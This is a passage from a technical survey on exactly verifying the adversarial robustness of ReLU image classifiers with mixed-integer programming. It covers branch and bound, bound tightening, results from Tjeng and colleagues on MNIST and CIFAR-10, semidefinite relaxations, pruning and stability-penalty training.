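so the margin is at least 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The linear program improves on the interval bound because it keeps track of x₂, which cancels out in the sum. But −0.5 is still negative, so it does not prove robustness either.

### The search tree

Solvers close the remaining gap by branch and bound. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* describes the standard procedure. The solver first solves the linear relaxation of the whole problem. If a variable that must be a whole number comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two subproblems, one with the variable rounded down and one with it rounded up. It then solves the relaxation of each and repeats the process. Each subproblem is a node of a tree. A node needs no further splitting if its bound already settles the question, if its constraints contradict each other, or if its solution has whole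 numbers wherever they are required.

For a robustness proof, a node is closed once its lower bound on the margin is positive. Five nodes are enough for the small network:

```
1. nothing fixed              bound −0.5   split on a₁
├── 2. a₁ = 0                 bound +0.5   closed
└── 3. a₁ = 1                 bound −0.5   split on a₂
    ├── 4. a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0     bound +0.5   closed
    └── 5. a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1     bound +0.5   closed
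```

At node 1, the relaxation reaches −0.5 along the whole edge x₁ = 1, and a solver normally returns an endpoint of that edge, say (1, −1). There z₁ = 0, but the triangle still allows y₁ = 1, with a₁ = ½. Since a₁ is a fraction, the solver splits on it.

Node 2 switches the z₁ unit off, so y₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The other unit is still relaxed, but its output can't exceed 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.

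Node 3 switches the z₁ unit on, so y₁ = x₁ + x₂. The other unit's output, y₂, can be as large as (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so the two outputs add up to at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This expression is largest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals 3, which gives a bound of −0.5 again. At that corner z₂ = 0, y₂ = 1 and a₂ = ½. Because a₂ is not an integer, the solver splits on it.

At nodes 4 and 5 both units have a fixed state, so nothing is relaxed. The margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ at node 4 and 2.5 − 2x₁ at node 5, and neither can fall below 0.5. Every branch has a positive bound, so the input is robust. The version of the program that searches for a counterexample adds the constraint m ≤ 0, which leaves nodes 2, 4 and 5 with no solution.

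The tree took five linear programs, one more than checking each on/off pattern separately, but it saves work when there are more units. Node 2 dealt with two patterns at once because the z₂ unit never needed a fixed state there. In a problem with 50 unstable units, closing a node after fixing ten of them avoids checking 2⁴⁰ patterns separately, about a trillion.

Tighter inequalities can make the tree smaller. As Tjeng and colleagues note, the triangle is the tightest convex description of a ReLU when only the bounds on z are known, but not when z is a sum of several inputs that each have bounds. In the small network, x₁ never exceeds 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, so the bound at node 1 would be +0.5 and no split would be needed.

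*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the complete family of such inequalities for one unit. Their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the solver adds only those that the current solution violates. On the paper's smaller MNIST problems, this was seven times faster than Gurobi's default way of adding inequalities. The family is complete only for each unit separately, so a relaxation of the whole network can still combine states that never occur together. According to Vidal and Ferry, a related version that adds variables instead of inequalities can be slower than the plain encoding, even though its bounds are tighter.

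### A counterexample that a gradient attack can miss

If c is 1.8 and the rest of the network is unchanged, the original input still has a margin of 1.8, but every value in the earlier table falls by 0.7. The exact minimum is therefore −0.2, and the input is not robust. The solver finds this quickly. At node 2, the relaxation returns (1, −1) with whole-number values for both binary variables, so the solution describes the real network. Running the network on that point gives 1.8 − 0 − 2 = −0.2, which confirms the result.

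A gradient attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a point in the ball and repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. Both units are off wherever x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both negative, which is a triangle covering a quarter of the square. The margin is 1.8 throughout this triangle, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. An attack that starts at (0, 0) usually gets stuck too, because common software packages set the gradient of a ReLU at zero to zero.

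The gradient leads towards the edge x₁ = 1 from the other three quarters, and the attack succeeds if it takes enough steps. Tjeng and colleagues likewise describe PGD's chance of success from one random start as the share of the ball from which gradient steps lead to an adversarial example. Ten random starts would all fail here only about once in a million attempts. Picking points at random succeeds much less often than following the gradient, because only about 5% of the square has a negative margin. In an image classifier, however, nobody knows beforehand how large the region without a useful gradient is, so an attack could fail because the image is robust or because the starts were unlucky.

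In the same network, an invalid bound can produce a false proof of robustness. Suppose a programming mistake sets u = 0.8 instead of 2 for both units. The inequalities y ≤ 0.8a and y ≥ z then exclude every input at which z₁ or z₂ exceeds 0.8. The two outputs add up to at most 1.6, so the program returns a minimum margin of +0.2 even though an adversarial example exists.

### Tightening the bounds

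Every unit needs valid bounds l and u before the search starts, and tighter bounds help in two ways. They make the triangles smaller, and they show more units to be stable, which removes binary variables. Loose bounds early in the network also make the bounds in later layers looser. Tjeng and colleagues discuss three ways to compute them:

- Interval arithmetic looks only at the previous layer. For the upper bound on a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adds up the results.
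- Linear programming uses all the earlier layers, with triangles in place of the unstable ReLUs. It needs one linear program for each bound.
- A full MILP keeps the binary variables of the earlier layers and gives the best possible bounds, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of those variables. Stopping it early still gives a valid bound, though perhaps a loose one.

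Running the more accurate methods on every unit would waste a lot of time. A more precise bound is useless once a unit is known to be always on or always off. An always-off unit, for example, outputs 0 however far below zero z stays. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for units that might still be unstable. They call this progressive bounds tightening, and in their experiments they used no bounding method more precise than linear programming. The first layer never needs linear programming, because the pixels vary independently and interval arithmetic is already exact.

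Suppose, for example, that m = c − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is the input to another ReLU rather than the final margin.

| c | Interval lower bound | Linear programming lower bound | Exact minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | not needed | 2.5 | always on, no binary variable |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | always on, no binary variable |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | binary variable needed |

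With c = 2.5 the unit is always on, but neither method can show it. The number of units counted as unstable therefore depends on the method that computed the bounds, and it is an upper limit on the number that actually switch.

MIPVerify also saves time in smaller ways. It computes a unit's upper bound first and skips the lower bound if the upper bound is not positive. It also stops an optimisation as soon as a bound passes the value that determines the unit's state. If an optimisation runs out of time, MIPVerify keeps the tighter of the best bound so far and the interval bound.

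Bounds also depend on the region they have to cover. If the original input to the small network is instead (0.6, 0) and ε = 0.2, then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, so z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.2 and 1. Both units are always on, and with c = 2.5 the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.9. Bounds computed for the whole square would still run from −2 to 2 and leave both units unstable. A verifier could compute those bounds once and reuse them for every input, but Tjeng and colleagues compute new bounds for each image.

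### Why it was fast on a network with 4,804 ReLUs

Tjeng and colleagues tested these choices on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, a layer of 100 units and 4,804 ReLUs in all. Its developers had used certified training, which makes a network easier to verify by minimising an upper bound on its worst-case loss. At ε = 0.1, the verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image on a machine with eight processors and 8 GB of memory. It settled all 10,000 test images in about ten hours, giving an exact adversarial accuracy of about 95.6%.

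On average, only 121 of the 4,804 units were unstable, while about 3,130 were always off and 1,553 always on. The bounds also ruled out 6.6 of the ten classes on average. Even 121 binary variables allow about 10³⁶ patterns, but for more than 95% of the images the solver explored no nodes, because the precomputed bounds were tight enough to settle the image without splitting on any variable. About one image in a thousand needed 700 nodes or more, and the hardest needed 1,387.

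To find out how much each part of the preparation contributed, Tjeng and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the average time per image:

| Version | Computing bounds | Search | Total | Mean nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds not restricted to the ball | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
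| Same constant for both bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, the method uses linear programming to bound every unit from the start. This doubles the time spent computing bounds but doesn't change the number of nodes the solver explores, as expected, because the bounds that matter are just as tight.

When the bounds cover every valid image instead of only the ball, the average rises to 58 seconds. Nearly all of that time is spent on search, because far more units look unstable. The average excludes the 3,593 seconds needed to compute the shared bounds once. Spread over 10,000 images, this adds only about 0.4 seconds each, but verifying a single image would mean waiting about an hour before the search began.

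The largest slowdown came when Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a unit with l = −0.1 and u = 2, the relaxation with separate bounds overestimates the output by at most 0.2/2.1, or about 0.1. With M = 2, the overestimate at z = 0 is 1, about ten times as much. The average time rose to about 4,600 seconds per image, and at that rate 10,000 images would take the same machine about 530 days. Search took only 133 of the 4,600 seconds. The rest went into computing bounds, probably because looser triangles in the early layers leave many more later units that need linear programming, and make each of those programs harder to solve.

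Four earlier MILP verifiers had neither progressive tightening nor bounds restricted to the ball, and only the one by Fischetti and Jo used separate values for l and u. Tjeng and colleagues did not run these verifiers because their code was not public, so the ablation provides only an indirect comparison. It suggests that all four would have been at least ten times slower on this network, and most of them far slower than that.

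The choice of solver made a smaller difference. Replacing Gurobi with the open-source solver Cbc raised the average time from 3.5 to 19 seconds and left about 0.5% of the images unresolved. GLPK, another open-source solver, took 36 seconds on average and left almost 4% unresolved.

### The same architecture after a different training method

A second network with the same 4,804 ReLUs was much harder to verify. Tjeng and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples from PGD, without a certified bound. At ε = 0.1 it had 546 unstable units on average, and the verifier took 136 seconds per image, almost 40 times as long as for the certified network. At least half of the images still needed no splitting, but one in twenty needed more than 3,500 nodes, and about 3% reached the 1,200-second limit.

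| Network | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Classes ruled out | Mean nodes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8 | 46 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
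| One layer of 500, certified with a different relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 4,641 | 312 |
| Residual network for CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 41 | 15 |

The first five rows are MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The last is a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. The network that takes longest to verify has only 500 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that the time depends less on the total number of units than on how many are unstable and how many classes have not been ruled out.

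That fits the two networks with identical architecture, but the pattern is weaker across architectures. The residual network has by far the most unstable units and still takes only 15 seconds. Part of the reason may be that it misclassifies 73% of the test images before any perturbation, and each of those images is already a counterexample. The number of unstable units also doesn't measure how much each one affects the margin. If the relaxation overestimates a unit's output but later layers give that output little weight, the solver may never need to split on the unit.

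Stability can also depend sharply on the radius. The number of unstable units in the small certified network, which was trained for ε = 0.1, jumps as soon as ε exceeds 0.102. The slow network with 500 ReLUs and the adversarially trained one with two layers of 200 show no such jump. A network that is easy to verify at its training radius can therefore be much harder to verify at a slightly larger one.

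Changing the weights after training can also make verification easier. In the network with one layer of 500 units, many weights were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in its hidden layer and the smallest 25% in its output layer to zero and scaled up the rest. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.04 points, the average time dropped from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. However, the results apply only to the altered network.

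### Finding the nearest adversarial example

The same encoding can find the minimum adversarial distance directly, without repeatedly halving an interval. The radius becomes a variable e, the constraints e ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and e ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ hold for every pixel, and the solver minimises e over the images that the network misclassifies. For the small network with c = 1.8, the minimum distance is 0.9, because the margin reaches zero at (0.9, 0) and at no point closer in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ1 norm needs one extra variable per pixel, and the ℓ2 norm needs a solver that supports quadratic objectives.

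MIPVerify's *Single Image*, the documentation page for testing one image, lists this search for the closest adversarial example as the default objective. The alternative is to find the example at which the target class's score exceeds the others by the largest margin. The drawback of searching for the closest example is that the radius is no longer fixed, so the bounds have to hold over a larger region unless an attack has already supplied an upper limit on the distance.

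Tjeng and colleagues found their method 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex for ℓ∞ distances on small MNIST networks. They took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues' published results instead of running Reluplex themselves, but different hardware is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Where the encoding becomes too slow

The encoding is still in use. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes it as the basis for many verification algorithms, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to cover the balls around several images with one program. If that program has no solution, all the images are robust. Researchers are also still studying the trade-off between time spent on bounds and time saved in the search, which *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) measures for MILP models of trained networks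 in general.

However, a full MILP can fail even on a small network if the network wasn't trained for verification. Liao and colleagues tried one on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units at ε = 0.026, allowing 10,000 seconds per image. Attacks had shown that at most 90% of the 100 test images could be robust. The MILP proved 40% robust and took about 6,100 seconds per image on average. Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image for a certified network with nearly ten times as many ReLUs, at a radius almost four times as large.

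Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit of MILP methods at a few thousand ReLUs, but that figure is rough. The solver timed out on only 0.31% of the images for the residual network, which had more than 100,000 ReLUs, yet this network is too hard with only 500.

Liao and colleagues respond by giving binary variables only to the units that matter most for the bound they are computing, and using triangle relaxations for the rest. For the output layer of the network with 500 ReLUs, they use 14 to 17 binary variables. They first run a branch-and-bound verifier on graphics processors for up to ten seconds, then apply the partial MILP to the remaining images. This left 13% of the images undecided and took an average of 46 seconds per image. A partial MILP is still an incomplete method because it relaxes some of the units.

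## The first exact measurements on handwritten digits

Tjeng's master's thesis (2018) gives the first exact adversarial accuracy of a neural network on the full MNIST test set, and the conference paper repeats it. The network classifies 95.62% of the 10,000 digits correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel. For each of the other 438 digits, the solver produced an adversarial example. The network had 4,804 units, compared with 200 in the largest MNIST network previously checked with a complete verifier.

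The network came from Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their certificate had proved 94.18% of the digits robust, when the only other certified figure for MNIST at this radius was about 65%. Kolter and Wong wrote that approaches based on integer programming "seem highly unlikely to ever scale" to problems the size of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. An exact result on MNIST doesn't refute that, but the measurement took ten hours, only about twice as long as they had spent training the network on a graphics card.

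### Eleven networks

Tjeng and colleagues measured nine MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks. Eight of the eleven came from certified training with Kolter and Wong's linear relaxation. The small convolutional architecture appears four times on MNIST, trained separately for radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so these rows describe four different networks.

The large convolutional network, which has 48,064 ReLUs, comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018). That paper made certified training practical at this size by estimating the bound with random projections, so the computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically.

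Tjeng and colleagues trained two more networks on adversarial examples from PGD. For both, they added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero. They trained the network with two layers of 200 units against perturbations of up to 0.15, but used 0.1 for the measurement.

The last network has one hidden layer of 500 units. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained it to minimise a bound from a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that can express relations between pairs of units.

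With the limit of 1,200 seconds per image, all eleven test sets take about 76 days on one eight-processor machine, and the network with 500 units accounts for nearly half of that time. Each image is a separate problem, so several machines can share the work.

The table gives the results as percentages of the test set. In the solver column, a single number is exact, and a range means that the solver reached the time limit on some images.

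| Network and training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | PGD attack | Solver | Earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 94.18 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 82.50 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 37.51 |
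| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 98.81 | 97.38 | 97.26–97.27 | 95.55 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 88.84 | 80.30 | 75.81–75.88 | 58.02 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 99.04 | 95.90 | 92.79–95.79 | none |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 84.59 |
| One layer of 500, semidefinite | 0.1 | 95.82 | 88.49 | 69.19–85.64 | 65.23 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
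| Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 60.86 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 | 46.41 |
| Residual, certified | 8/255 | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 | 21.48 |

Five of the eleven values are exact, and only one image is unresolved for the large network at ε = 0.1. Neither CIFAR-10 value is exact, but the ranges are narrow. PGD and the earlier certificate together left 536 images unresolved for the small CIFAR-10 network, and the solver reduced that number to 36. For the residual network, it reduced the number from 200 to 31.

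In every row, the solver proved more images robust than the earlier certificate had. It also found more adversarial examples than PGD, including one for every image on which PGD had succeeded.

An earlier version of the paper gives the exact accuracy of the network with two layers of 200 as 90.32%, six images more than the 90.26% in the table. If the weights and the test set were the same, at least one of the values is wrong. The difference is far too small to affect any comparison between these networks, but it is a reason not to rely on the last digit.

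How useful the result is also depends on the solver. All the figures above come from Gurobi. On the small certified network at ε = 0.1, the attack and the certificate had already placed the adversarial accuracy between 94.18% and 95.89%. The open-source solver Cbc gave a much narrower range of 95.18% to 95.70%, but GLPK gave 92.70% to 96.50%, which is wider than the range already known.

### What the undecided images turned out to be

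An exact value also gives a way to check the two cheaper methods. Before the solver ran, some images had neither an adversarial example from PGD nor a proof from the certificate. Subtracting the columns shows how many there were and what became of them:

| Network | ε | Undecided before | Had an adversarial example | Were robust | Share with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 171 | 27 | 144 | 16% |
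| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 796 | 114 | 682 | 14% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 1,233 | 309 | 924 | 25% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 2,327 | 976 | 1,351 | 42% |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 638 | 71 | 567 | 11% |

In all five cases, most of the undecided images were robust, so the accuracy under attack was closer to the exact accuracy than the certified lower bound was. This shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because the error of the attack, PGD, varied widely. PGD overestimated the small network's accuracy by 0.27 points at ε = 0.1, and the corresponding network's by 9.76 points at ε = 0.4. A correction calibrated on the networks for 0.1 and 0.2 would therefore have been badly wrong for the one for 0.4. The images PGD missed were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the permitted radius.

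The certificate's shortfall grew too, from 1.44 points at ε = 0.1 to 13.51 at ε = 0.4. Because both errors grow with ε, Tjeng and colleagues expected complete verification to become more useful at larger radii. They recommended running attacks and incomplete verifiers first, then using the solver only on the images that remain undecided.

The exact values combine the effect of the radius with the effect of training. The network for ε = 0.4 misclassifies more than a quarter of the unperturbed digits, so it is a much worse classifier than the others, and it is also tested against larger perturbations. Separating the two effects would require measuring a single network at all four radii.

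### A ranking that the certificates got backwards

At ε = 0.3, the earlier certificates proved 64.97% of the digits robust for the small network and 58.02% for the large one. Anyone choosing between them on certified accuracy would have picked the small network.

The large network is in fact more robust. Its adversarial accuracy is at least 75.81%, and the small network's is exactly 74.21%. The large network's value is a lower bound because seven images timed out, but even if all seven have adversarial examples, its accuracy is 1.6 percentage points higher.

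The certified lower bound was 9 points below the small network's exact adversarial accuracy and almost 18 points below the large network's. The gap is probably wider for the large network because it has more layers, and each layer of relaxed ReLUs loosens the bounds for the next. The certified figures therefore depended on how tight the relaxation was for each network as well as on how robust the network was.

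PGD ranked the two networks correctly, with 80.30% for the large one and 77.30% for the small one. But attacks are not reliable for ranking networks in general, because the share of adversarial examples that PGD missed varied from network to network.

The large network's lead of 1.6 points is unlikely to come from the sampling of test digits, since the standard error of the difference on 10,000 images would be about 0.6 points if the two results were independent. But each architecture was trained only once, so the comparison shows that this large network is more robust than this small one and provides little evidence about whether large networks are more robust in general.

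A second comparison, between adversarial and certified training of the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, remained unresolved. Accuracy under PGD was 95.90% with adversarial training and 95.89% with certified training, a difference of one image. The exact adversarial accuracy is 95.62% with certified training, but is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79% with adversarial training, so either network could be the more accurate.

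The adversarially trained network would have the higher adversarial accuracy only if at least 284 of its 300 unresolved images were robust. That is demanding but not absurd, given how many unresolved images were robust elsewhere. Its ordinary accuracy is higher, at 99.04% against 98.11%, but its adversarial accuracy can be at most 0.17 points higher and could be nearly three points lower.

Even this wide range was new information, because no earlier certificate existed for the adversarially trained convolutional network and its lower bound had been zero. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, note that earlier certificates for adversarially trained MNIST networks had covered only small radii such as 0.05. They credit Tjeng with reaching 0.1 at the same time as they did.

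### Where the solver failed

The solver clearly did worst on the network with 500 hidden units. It left 1,645 of the 10,000 digits unresolved, so the network's adversarial accuracy could be anywhere from 69.19% to 85.64%. This was also the only network on which the older semidefinite certificate succeeded where the solver did not, which happened for 372 digits on which the solver reached its time limit.

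Pooling the proofs from both programs raises the lower limit by 3.72 points, to 72.91%, and leaves 1,273 digits unresolved.

An incomplete method succeeded where a complete one timed out. This is possible because a semidefinite relaxation, unlike the solver's triangle bounds, represents products between units, so it can sometimes reach a proof without splitting.

The later relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues represents a ReLU with input s and output z by three constraints, z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The equation forces z to be either 0 or s, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The relaxation then replaces every number with a vector. A product of two numbers becomes a dot product, and the number itself becomes the dot product of its vector with a fixed unit vector e. Actual inputs correspond to the special case in which every vector is a multiple of e. Allowing other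 directions makes the problem convex, and therefore much easier to solve, but it also admits some solutions that don't correspond to any actual input.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two units of the small network whose search tree needed five nodes. With inputs between −1 and 1 and a margin of 2.5 minus the sum of the outputs, triangle bounds gave only −0.5. The semidefinite bound takes three steps:

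1. The equation z·(z − s) = 0 puts the vector z on a sphere with s as its diameter. The largest possible output is then (s·e + |s|)/2.
2. Adding this up for s = x₁ + x₂ and s = x₁ − x₂ gives x₁·e + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.
3. The input limits become |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1. The squares of the two lengths in step 2 add up to 2|x₁|² + 2|x₂|², which is at most 4, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2.

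The sum of the outputs is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is at least 0.09, so the proof does not require fixing either unit as on or off.

An older semidefinite relaxation, which works only for networks with one hidden layer, handled the 372 digits. The newer relaxation is an incomplete verifier, but it gave the best lower limit on the same network's adversarial accuracy. It certified about 80%, some ten points more than the mixed-integer solver. The solver's adversarial examples give an upper limit of roughly 86%.

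But semidefinite programs are slow to solve, and researchers are still trying to get the same proofs with less computation. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only selected products between pairs of units. They also treat each wrong class separately and use the slowest relaxation only for classes that faster ones could not rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, their method certified the same share of images as the semidefinite method and cut the average time by up to 86%.

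### Setting small weights to zero

Tjeng and colleagues made more progress with this network by pruning it (setting its smallest weights to zero). These weights hardly affect the classifications, but each one adds a term to the program, and very small coefficients cause numerical problems.

They tried three levels of pruning without retraining the network, and found that scaling up the remaining weights made little difference.

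| Weights set to zero (hidden layer, output layer) | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Unresolved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.82% | 69.19–85.64% | 16.45% | 312 |
| 50%, 25% | 95.78% | 74.75–85.40% | 10.65% | 196 |
| 80%, 25% | 95.78% | 81.74–84.97% | 3.23% | 70 |
| 90%, 25% | 95.07% | 81.24–82.03% | 0.79% | 22 |

Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights raised the proved share by 12.55 points. Pruning made the measurement more precise, but the ranges don't show that it made the network more robust. The original network's accuracy could be as high as 85.64%, which is above the highest value possible for the pruned version.

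At 90% the trade-off starts to look worse. The range is now less than a point wide, but its upper end has dropped to 82.03% and ordinary accuracy by 0.75 points. The proved share is also slightly lower than at 80%, even though fewer images timed out. Tjeng and colleagues think the true adversarial accuracy had probably fallen by then, which seems right. They suggest that building sparsity into training would work better than cutting weights afterwards.

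### Training networks to be easier to verify

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) followed that suggestion in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They started with ordinary adversarial training on the small convolutional architecture, added one change at a time, and then ran the same mixed-integer verifier on the result at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Unstable units | Solver seconds |
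|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19–96% | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17–95.98% | 505 | 22 |
| + small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13–94.93% | 503 | 12 |
| + rarely switching units replaced | 98.94% | 91.58–94.45% | 278 | 6.4 |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33–94.38% | 101 | 0.5 |

The top row covers only the first 100 test images, with a limit of an hour per image, because the full set would have taken too long. Its ordinary accuracy, however, is for the full test set. The verifier proved 19 of the 100 robust, found adversarial examples for 4 and left 77 unresolved. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

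Most of the improvement came from the plain penalty on the weights, a standard technique that many people use for other reasons. Setting the remaining small weights to zero then halved the solving time but barely changed the number of unstable units. Sparse weights evidently help by making each linear program smaller, regardless of any effect on the number of cases.

Xiao and colleagues replace a ReLU with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and let its input pass through unchanged if it is off for fewer than 10%. Neither replacement needs a binary variable.

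The stability penalty is the new idea. For a unit whose input lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, Xiao and colleagues add

−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The product u·l is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2, the penalty is about +1. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, it is −0.66, and with l = 0.5 and u = 2, where the unit is always on, it is −0.96. Training can therefore lower the loss by pushing bounds towards the same side of zero. Simply counting the unstable units would give training no direction to follow, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count as it was.

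The bounds come from interval arithmetic because training has to recompute them constantly. Interval arithmetic overestimates the number of unstable units but includes all of them, so every unit that might need a binary variable gets a penalty. Xiao and colleagues reduced the overestimate by carrying exact expressions through units that are always on. In the third layer of the network trained without the stability penalty, this cut the overestimate from 120% to 37%.

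They repeated the comparison in five settings. In the next table, "without" means all the changes except the stability penalty, and "with" means all the changes including the penalty. The upper end of each range is the smaller of the PGD figure and the verifier's own limit.

| Setting | Ordinary accuracy, without → with | Adversarial accuracy, without | Adversarial accuracy, with | Solver seconds, without → with |
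|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68% | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% | 6.4 → 0.5 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% | 9.4 → 1.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% | 11.8 → 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% | 21.8 → 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% | 82.9 → 22.3 |

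On MNIST, the penalty reduced ordinary accuracy by less than half a point and made the solver 4 to 13 times faster. These speedups exclude the time taken to prepare each program. At ε = 0.1, preparation took 9.6 seconds without the penalty and 5.0 seconds with it. With preparation included, the total time fell from about 16 seconds to 5.5, about a factor of three.

Ordinary accuracy dropped much more on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, it fell by ten points, while the proved share nearly tripled. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units. At that radius, the penalty cut their average number from 666 to 54.

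The penalty may or may not have made these networks more robust. In all five settings, the range with the penalty lies entirely inside the range without it, so the true accuracy could have gone up or down. It could have fallen by at most 0.12 points at MNIST 0.1, but by as much as 11 points at CIFAR-10 8/255. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise at 8/255 mainly to the verifier finishing more of its proofs in time, and the ranges in the other settings fit that explanation too.

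A larger penalty makes verification even faster. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, one setting reduced unstable units to 16% of their number without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point.

Larger networks were still hard to verify exactly. Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger network with six layers and verified it on the first 1,000 test images. At ε = 0.1 the verifier resolved every image and gave an exact adversarial accuracy of 95.6%, though preparing each program took more than two and a half minutes. At ε = 0.3, for a network trained with the same recipe, the verifier could only narrow the accuracy to between 59.6% and 83.7%.

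### Comparing training methods on nearly exact figures

Published certified accuracies are hard to compare across training methods because each method has its own certificate. Most of that difficulty disappears here because the small MNIST networks of both groups share an architecture, a test set and a verifier that leaves few images unresolved.

| ε | Certified training: ordinary | Certified training: adversarial | Adversarial training with stability penalty: ordinary | Adversarial training with stability penalty: adversarial |
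|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.62% | 98.68% | 94.33–94.38% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 89.32% | 98.10% | 89.79–89.98% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 74.21% | 97.33% | 80.68–81.70% |

At ε = 0.1, the network from certified training is more robust by more than one percentage point. At ε = 0.2, the adversarially trained network is ahead by about half a point, which could be due to chance in the test sample. At ε = 0.3, it is ahead by at least six points, and its accuracy on unperturbed digits is almost nine points higher.

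One plausible explanation is that certified training requires a network to satisfy a loose bound as well as be robust, and that satisfying this bound lowers accuracy more as the radius grows and the bound gets looser. But the certified networks use the 2017 version of the method, and Xiao and colleagues list a later certified-training result by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with 82.0% at ε = 0.3 and an ordinary accuracy of 96.6%. The 82.0% figure is based on 500 test images and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it can't be distinguished from 80.68–81.70%.

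## Evidence from attacks: upper bounds on adversarial accuracy

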